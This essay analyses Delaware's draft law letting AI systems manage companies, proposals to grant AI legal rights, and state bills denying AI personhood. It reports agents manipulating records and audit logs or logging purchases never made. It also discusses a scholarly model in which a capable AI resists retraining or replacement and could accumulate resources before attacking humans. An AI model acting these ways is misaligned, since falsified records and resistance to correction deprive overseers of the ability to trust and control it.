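Read literally, the draft is hardest on the owners best able to pay. A rich company would do better to put its AI system in an ordinary subsidiary, which it would have no duty to add money to. An owner with few assets would give up less by choosing an AIC. The committee could correct this by requiring insurance or a guarantee from whoever owns the member. Fasken reports that critics have asked whether the law should require both.

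### How the draft came about

In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a joint resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a sandbox. Senator Stephanie Hansen said the framework would put Delaware ahead of other states in testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News, the state's press service. Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission an AI agent probably could not start an LLC under existing rules because of the "human touches" in them. Her view is compatible with Nay's argument in *Science* about LLCs without humans, since a human may have to sign the founding document of a company that software then runs.

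By the end of that year, a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan was working on a framework and Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a separate group to study possible structures, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025). In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone incorporate with an AI agent and stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox initiative. Spotlight Delaware found no clear sign that a large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. The subcommittee presented the draft in June.

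The *Fortune* article made Norm Ai's involvement public a month later. The company turns laws and regulations into instructions for AI systems and, according to the article, leads a public-private partnership to develop the framework for working with industry. It is unclear how much the company contributed to the bill. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reported that the Department of State declined in September to say whether it was paying Norm Ai or had a written agreement with it.

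Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for that business. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, so it would take 20,000 of them to add 1% to that $2 billion. Reaching that number would require a permanent law and far more demand than a supervised pilot is likely to show.

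### Objections and replies

Supporters argue that autonomous commerce is coming whether or not the law provides for it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez predict that, without legal provision, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Callahan notes that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its stock trading platforms, and says no party is clearly accountable when such agents cause harm. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject because so many companies register there.

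Callahan's point about accountability seems overstated. When Morgan Stanley's customers suffer a loss because of an AI agent, the bank is an obvious defendant, and *Moffatt* shows how little a company gains by blaming its software. Responsibility is unclear when the company has no money or no owner. The draft would help when there is no owner, but only if the founder had chosen to apply. A founder who wanted to avoid responsibility could still use an ordinary LLC.

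David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". He has a good case that it isn't needed, because an ordinary company can already use an AI system to make its contracts and can sell to individuals while doing so. The AIC mainly protects its owner from being treated as the user of the tool, in return for disclosure, supervision and a time limit. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define "where exactly liability lands", not to shield anyone from it. That is hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's account of the incentive.

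Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the *Financial Times* that he expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Whether he is right depends on how courts read sections 81-402 and 81-403. If creditors can enforce the duty to add capital, the shield is weaker than an ordinary LLC's when the member has money. If they can't, the shield is stronger, because an LLC's owner has no statutory defence against the claim that the company's software was the owner's tool. A legislature could settle this with one sentence on whether the duty has an upper limit.

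Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, sees no overall plan in the draft for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies might cause. The draft leaves much of that plan to the committee, which can admit any lawful business except a bank. Asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded "fair enough" but doubted that any company would do it. The committee could not exempt a plant from federal law. A trucking firm or a medical supplier is a better test of Bruner's objection, because the state controls some of the rules and a mistake could kill someone who had never dealt with the AIC.

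Fasken also objects that an AI manager has no job, reputation or liberty to lose, and fear of losing these is part of why people behave well in business. The company's member is one step removed from the AI's decisions. The draft partly addresses this by making the member owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care. But only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so a claim against the member would probably have to wait until the Court of Chancery appointed a receiver to wind up the company.

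Supervisors would rely heavily on the records, which the AI manager writes itself. Fasken asks how anyone could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence, and cites recent incidents in which agents manipulated records and audit logs. An agent can also log something false by mistake, as Vendo did when it recorded purchases it had not made. Bank statements and suppliers' invoices would be a useful check, since the agent does not control them.

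Fasken also describes a safeguard that the Delaware General Assembly's June draft lacks. It says each AIC must have limits on its activities built into its AI system before it starts work, and the system must check each planned activity against them. The June draft requires only a stated purpose, a record of actions and the ability to switch the agent off. Fasken may have seen a later version or been describing rules that officials intend to add, but no later text seems to be public. Requiring built-in limits could create a market for Norm Ai, which encodes rules into AI systems.

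James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, was concerned about that kind of interest and wrote to Meyer on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He feared that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests could use the rules to keep out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer's office at first said only that it was reviewing the letter. Zeberkiewicz's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, replied that practising lawyers have always helped to write Delaware's company statutes and that the legislature makes the decisions.

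The legislature returns in January 2027. The bill would need three-fifths of the members of each house (25 votes in the House and 13 in the Senate) because Delaware's constitution requires that majority for a new tax or licence fee. Without the $1,000 tax and the fees, a simple majority would probably be enough.

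## Whether to grant AI legal status or rule it out

Delaware's draft would let an AI system manage a company without giving the system any rights of its own. Some scholars want legislatures to go further and make AI systems legal persons. Four US states have passed laws against that, and lawmakers in several others have proposed barring AI systems from holding company offices as well.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

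Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems rights for the sake of human safety, whether or not the systems deserve them. They have in mind systems at least as capable as people, with long-term plans and goals that their makers did not quite intend. A maker will want to retrain or replace a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, because one with 80% overlap would be worth much more. Retraining or replacement would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and the maker has a reason to act before it can. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by striking first whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

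They argue that a promise never to switch an AI system off would not help much, because humans would be tempted to break it as AI systems grew more powerful, and the systems would expect that. A comprehensive peace treaty would fail too, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. They propose many small contracts instead. Humans might give an AI system computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and both sides would gain and want to trade again. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 40% of the original total to each side on average, so both should prefer an equal split, and trade would make the total grow.

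Rights would not guarantee peace even in Salib and Goldstein's model. Once contracts are possible, each side does best by cooperating only if it expects the other to cooperate, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. They think granting the rights would itself help, because it would show AI systems that humans meant to trade.

The argument also depends on the system having lasting goals of its own. The AI system in the invoice business has no stake in the business, and the operator can delete it at any time. If it owned a tenth of the profits and could spend them on its own projects, it would have something to lose by misbehaving. But a rented model with a file of saved notes may have no projects of its own, in which case a share of the profits would not give it anything to lose. Salib and Goldstein themselves expect rights to make little difference to the safety of weak systems.

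### The fear of wealth and power

An AI system that can own property can also get rich. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears corporations with no human behind them that become hugely successful, lobby politicians and sue people. Brakel adds that software, unlike a company or a river, can copy itself overnight into millions of near-identical versions with the same interests. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting AI almost any right starts a slide towards human disempowerment.

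Salib and Goldstein concede that the danger is real for a system strong enough to threaten humans but not yet strong enough to beat them without heavy losses. It might trade peacefully, save its earnings and buy computing until it no longer needed to trade with humans or feared their resistance, and then attack. They would attach duties to the rights. The law might forbid a system to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. The system might also have to log its use of computing and give regulators copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how far a breach moved the system towards being ungovernable, because the breach may harm nobody at the time. They would also withhold any right to self-improvement, reproduction or comprehensive privacy.

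Whether this is a good bargain depends largely on their model's assumption that conflict with such a system is practically certain if it has no rights. If so, rights can hardly make conflict more likely, though they could make a conflict that came later much worse. If developers can instead build capable systems that accept correction, rights would bring far less benefit and be just as risky. Enforcing the duties would also require a regulator that could find every copy of a system and see what it was buying, and governments struggle to track even ordinary companies that closely.

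AI Frontiers instead replies that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth and influence without any legal status. Harari's corporation with no human behind it could also exist without AI personhood if the courts accept Bayern's memberless LLC. So denying AI legal personhood protects people against a system that owns things in its own name, but not against one that works through a company.

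### Who answers for the harm

When an AI system does harm, a court may find that no human was careless. The European Parliament had this problem in mind when it adopted a resolution on robots in February 2017. In a passage Ehrett quotes, it raised the possibility that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The aim was compensation, and the resolution did not propose freestanding rights for robots.

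Experts in AI and other fields replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the EU took no further steps towards it. In 2020 the European Parliament itself wanted any reform of liability law to start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, considered legal personality for AI in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The paper describes it as a "perhaps radical" option and does not recommend it. Its arguments in favour are that personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems a reason of their own to avoid harm. Its arguments against are that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and that it would be difficult to let a system hold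 enough money to be worth suing. The innovation and shield arguments concern the same effect, because limiting developers' liability encourages them but leaves claimants with less to collect.

The Commission also asks whether AI persons should have owners, as companies have shareholders, and whether those owners should have limited liability. English law gives limited liability only to companies that register, name their directors and controllers, and file accounts. The Commission asks, too, what standard of care an AI system should meet. A court could compare the system that released the faulty update with a competent human engineer, who would have tested it first. That comparison is harder to defend for a system that is better than any engineer at some tasks and worse at others. In July 2025 the Commission thought it unclear whether any AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality.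 Systems have improved considerably since then, but these questions have not become easier.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the best-known version of the shield objection in 2017. They warned that people could hide behind an electronic person to avoid a claim, and that the electronic person might violate others' rights without anyone being able to hold it to account. Brakel imagines a firm that sets up an AI entity, has it take the risky decisions and lets it fail. In the invoice business, the operator could transfer the tool and $5,000 to the system and leave the construction firm to sue the system.

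The best reply to the objection is that the operator can already do nearly the same with a thinly funded company. A legislature could require insurance before making AI systems legal persons, or keep the operator liable alongside the system. But the more of his liability the law preserves, the less the firm needs to sue the system. The firm can already sue the company, so suing the system as well would add only whatever the system itself owned.

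Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but doubts that they should. He would leave responsibility with users, owners and manufacturers. Brakel adds that nobody knows whether a fine would work on an AI system, and the mixed results of the purchasing-assistant and shared-pot experiments support this point.

Kaste (2026) reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that some legal scholars think people may soon need to pursue the AI itself as well as the company that made it. This argument seems weak for AI-directed companies, because the company is already a legal person that a victim can sue. It is stronger for a program that trades from its own crypto wallet with no company and no known operator. Personhood would give the victim a defendant, although a judgment would be worth little if only the program held the wallet's key.

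### Moral status

A separate argument is that some AI systems may come to deserve protection for their own sake. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest writes in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that sentient AI may deserve ethical considerations so far reserved mostly for humans. Hoel and Aguirre think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. They argue that even if the networks were conscious, a swarm of copies would lack the single enduring self on which natural personhood rests.

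Ehrett describes similar claims in New York, where an animal-rights group sued for the release of two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. An appeals court refused, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held responsible for their actions. An AI system that held money and could pay damages might meet that test better than a chimpanzee, even if it felt nothing, so the test seems a poor guide to which beings need protection. A legislature worried about suffering could forbid cruelty to AI systems, as it does for animals, without letting them own shares.

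### Laws that say AI is not a person

US legislators have mostly favored ruling out legal status for AI. AI Frontiers counts bills to exclude AI from personhood in 12 states since 2022, and four of the bills had become law by September 2026. The public seems to agree. In a June 2026 poll cited by Brakel, 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

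| State | Measure | Latest known status | Company offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Section 5-346 | Law since 2022 | Not addressed |
| North Dakota | Exclusion law | Law since 2023 | Not addressed |
| Utah | Exclusion law | Law since 2024 | Not addressed |
| Tennessee | Public Chapter 781 | Law since April 2026 | Not addressed |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Apparently not addressed |
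| Kentucky | Planned bill | Announced in September 2026 | Not known |
| Ohio | HB 469 | No committee vote as of November 2026 | Closed to AI |
| Missouri | SB 859 and HB 1769 | Committee hearings in early 2026, not enacted | Closed to AI |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Not enacted | Closed to AI |

Idaho's law was mainly about nature. Its sponsor introduced it before ChatGPT existed, and the public argument was over environmentalism and animal rights. The text, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. Companies formed since then hardly need that exception, because the ban does not mention companies.

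Utah's and North Dakota's laws likewise stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Utah's wording has spread to bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, where Rost found the same definitions and an identical list of 11 excluded categories. The Washington bill's sponsor was reacting to voters in the city of Everett, who had given a river legal rights, and his bill listed AI with atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the chimpanzee cases, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, in a case still pending in June 2026.

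Tennessee's law is the newest. According to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *HB 849* (2025), the Senate version became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, after a 93 to 2 vote in the House. Rost's article, published in June, still listed the bill as pending. The law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The bill as introduced, Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, also defined "life", "human being" and "natural person", but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person".

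The Tennessee sponsors wanted to respond to "AI CEOs" and chatbots on election ballots, according to the Tennessee House GOP. The same announcement says that corporations, firms, companies and associations may still count as persons. The definition of a person does not stop a Tennessee company from calling a program its chief executive, as NetDragon did with Tang Yu. It also does not affect the state's statute on LLCs managed by smart contracts.

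Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March for a bill to bar AI from legal personhood. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer and wanted to stop companies from blaming self-driving software for a crash. The bill later stalled in the Senate, but Maynard hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing that AI not be considered a person or be used to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

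Critics call these bans premature. Rost points out that none of the laws or bills he reviewed expires or provides for scientific review, and suggests a ten-year limit after which legislators would have to vote again. AI Frontiers would prefer narrower bans, for example on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts, and worries that a blanket ban also rules out a limited status designed only to make AI systems pay for harm. The bans seem to have done little harm so far, because no American court was about to recognise an AI system as a legal person, and a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But the laws take the question away from judges, and their supporters would lose very little by adding a review date.

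### Bills that would also close company offices

The Ohio and Missouri bills go further. Section 1357.04 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* provides that AI systems may not be "designated, appointed, or serve as" any officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any legal entity, and that any such appointment is void. The Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 859* and the House version summarised in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* contain the same rule in nearly the same words. AI Frontiers describes Wisconsin's AB 959 as another bill of this type.

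None of them has become law. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the House committee that handles AI bills, and has said that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. After the November 2026 election, he told News 5 Cleveland that none of the eight AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote. Lawmakers have until mid-December to pass them, and any bill that hasn't passed when the session ends has to start again.

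In Missouri, a Senate committee heard the bill in March. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions could invite lawsuits. The objection has some force, since the Ohio and Missouri bills both define "emergent properties" and then never use the term. It is also unclear whether "manager" covers someone who runs a shop. If it does, Andon Labs would have to change Luna's job to open a branch of Luna's gift shop in Columbus.

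### The invoice business under each kind of law

Suppose the invoice business were a Tennessee LLC whose human manager signs whatever the AI system sends. Public Chapter 781 would not change how it runs. The system already had no legal rights, the LLC is still a legal person, and the $18,000 hosting contract still binds the LLC because the law treats the software as the company's tool. The statute would defeat the already weak argument that a program is itself a "person" who can manage an LLC or benefit from a trust. It would not defeat Bayern's argument, because he treats the program as a term of the operating agreement.

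If the LLC were in Ohio and HB 469 had passed, the owner could not name the AI system as manager, but he has instead named a woman who receives $400 a month. A creditor might argue that the system "serves" in a "similar role" because it makes every decision, and those words are broader than "appointed". Even if a court agreed, section 1357.04 only voids purported appointments, and the system was never appointed. The woman would still be the manager, and her signature would still bind the company.

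The section could do more harm to a memberless LLC whose agreement leaves every decision to software. A court that saw the program as filling a role similar to a manager's could disregard that part of the agreement. The company would then have nobody to run it, and a judge might have to appoint someone to wind it up.

Other parts of the Ohio bill would matter more to the construction firm. The bill makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm the AI causes, and it defines an owner to include anyone who deploys, operates or exercises authority over the system. The operator configured the AI and told the manager to sign whatever it sent, so the firm could argue that he is an owner and that it therefore need not prove he was careless. If the firm won, his $500,000 and the company's $50,000 would cover 27.5% of its loss. He would reply that the company employed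 the AI and is therefore the responsible owner, which is also a fair reading.

Section 1357.07 would also help the firm, because it requires owners to keep "proper oversight and control" over any AI system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare or property. Failing to do so may be negligence, and an operator who has stopped monitoring his system would find such a claim hard to defend against.

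The bill's veil-piercing provisions are less generous. Under Missouri's version, a court may reach the people behind a company when its owners deliberately gave it too little capital, used its structure to obscure liability, or controlled the AI directly while using layers of companies to shield themselves. Ohio lists much the same grounds but words them as a protection, so that parents and key stakeholders are not liable through veil piercing for violations of the chapter unless the victim proves one of those grounds. With $100,000 in a single company, the operator would probably be safe from a veil-piercing claim in both states.

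Another clause would attribute any assets that an AI system manages to "the person responsible" for its development, deployment or operation. For the $70,000 in the bank, that could mean the model's supplier, the operator or the LLC. The LLC is the sensible reading, since the clause is presumably meant to stop software from owning things, and a "person" here includes a company. But the same reading would apply to an LLC with no members, or to two LLCs that own each other, and neither bill requires a human behind the company.

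### Wording that would reach a human who obeys

A legislature could borrow the UK's test for shadow directors and forbid directors and managers from habitually acting on an AI system's output. The ban would cover the woman who signs for the invoice business, but also a fund manager who follows a trading model. A breach would be as hard to prove as a false answer about AI control on an annual filing. Voiding what a director signed would be worse, because the hosting provider would bear the loss despite having done nothing wrong.

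It seems better to require that a human be able to stop the system than to regulate its obedience. Hoel and Aguirre recommend natural-person control over AI systems, registration, and decisions that a court can read. Beyond identifying who has power over the system, a statute could require every AI-directed company to have a natural person with that power and make that person liable for failing to supervise the system.

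The operator of the invoice business would satisfy this rule and would be on record as the person responsible. The $400-a-month nominee would not satisfy it unless the operator gave her the passwords. A memberless LLC would be in breach from the day its founder left. If the operator died, the company would need a new controller within the time the statute allowed. The person named might still never read a log, but the victim of a bad update would have someone to sue and a legal ground for the claim.

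Ohio's bill already comes close to this. It places a duty of oversight on an AI system's "owner", which may be a company. If the bill also required at least one owner of each system to be a natural person, the duty would always fall on a human. The hardest part would again be wording the rule to exclude ordinary business software.

### Companies formed in other states

An operator who disliked Ohio's rules could form his LLC in Delaware and keep selling to customers in Ohio. Section 1357.04 applies to "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", not only those formed in Ohio. But under the internal affairs doctrine, an Ohio court would normally apply Delaware law to decide who validly manages a Delaware company. If Ohio passed HB 469 and Delaware passed its AIC bill, Delaware might recognize an AI system as a company's lawful manager while Ohio treated the same appointment as void.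 Ohio's legislature could tell its courts to disregard Delaware law on this question, but that would invite a constitutional challenge and might hurt Ohio customers who needed to enforce contracts the AI manager had signed.

The clauses on harm and oversight would work better across state lines. A court usually applies its own state's law to an injury that happens there, wherever the defendant company was formed, so someone injured in Ohio could rely on these clauses against a Delaware LLC. Ohio could also ask for a named human controller when an out-of-state company registers to do business there. But a company that sells only online, like the invoice business, may not have to register.

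Laws like Tennessee's have a different gap. If another state declared an AI system to be a person, Tennessee's definition of a person would presumably still exclude it. But if Argentina created the "non-human corporations" that President Milei has proposed, they would come to Tennessee as corporations, which Tennessee law counts as persons.

Congress could set a national rule on whether AI can be a person, but no federal statute does so, and no bill on the question seems to have advanced. The Trump administration has pressed the states to limit AI regulation. HPPR describes an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws it considers more than "minimally burdensome", and a policy framework urging Congress to override them. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state. A law that only defines "person" would be an odd target, because it imposes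 no duties on AI companies. The oversight duties in the Ohio and Missouri bills are more open to challenge, though the Missouri bill's sponsor, Senator Mike Moon, says his bill does not conflict with the president's wishes.
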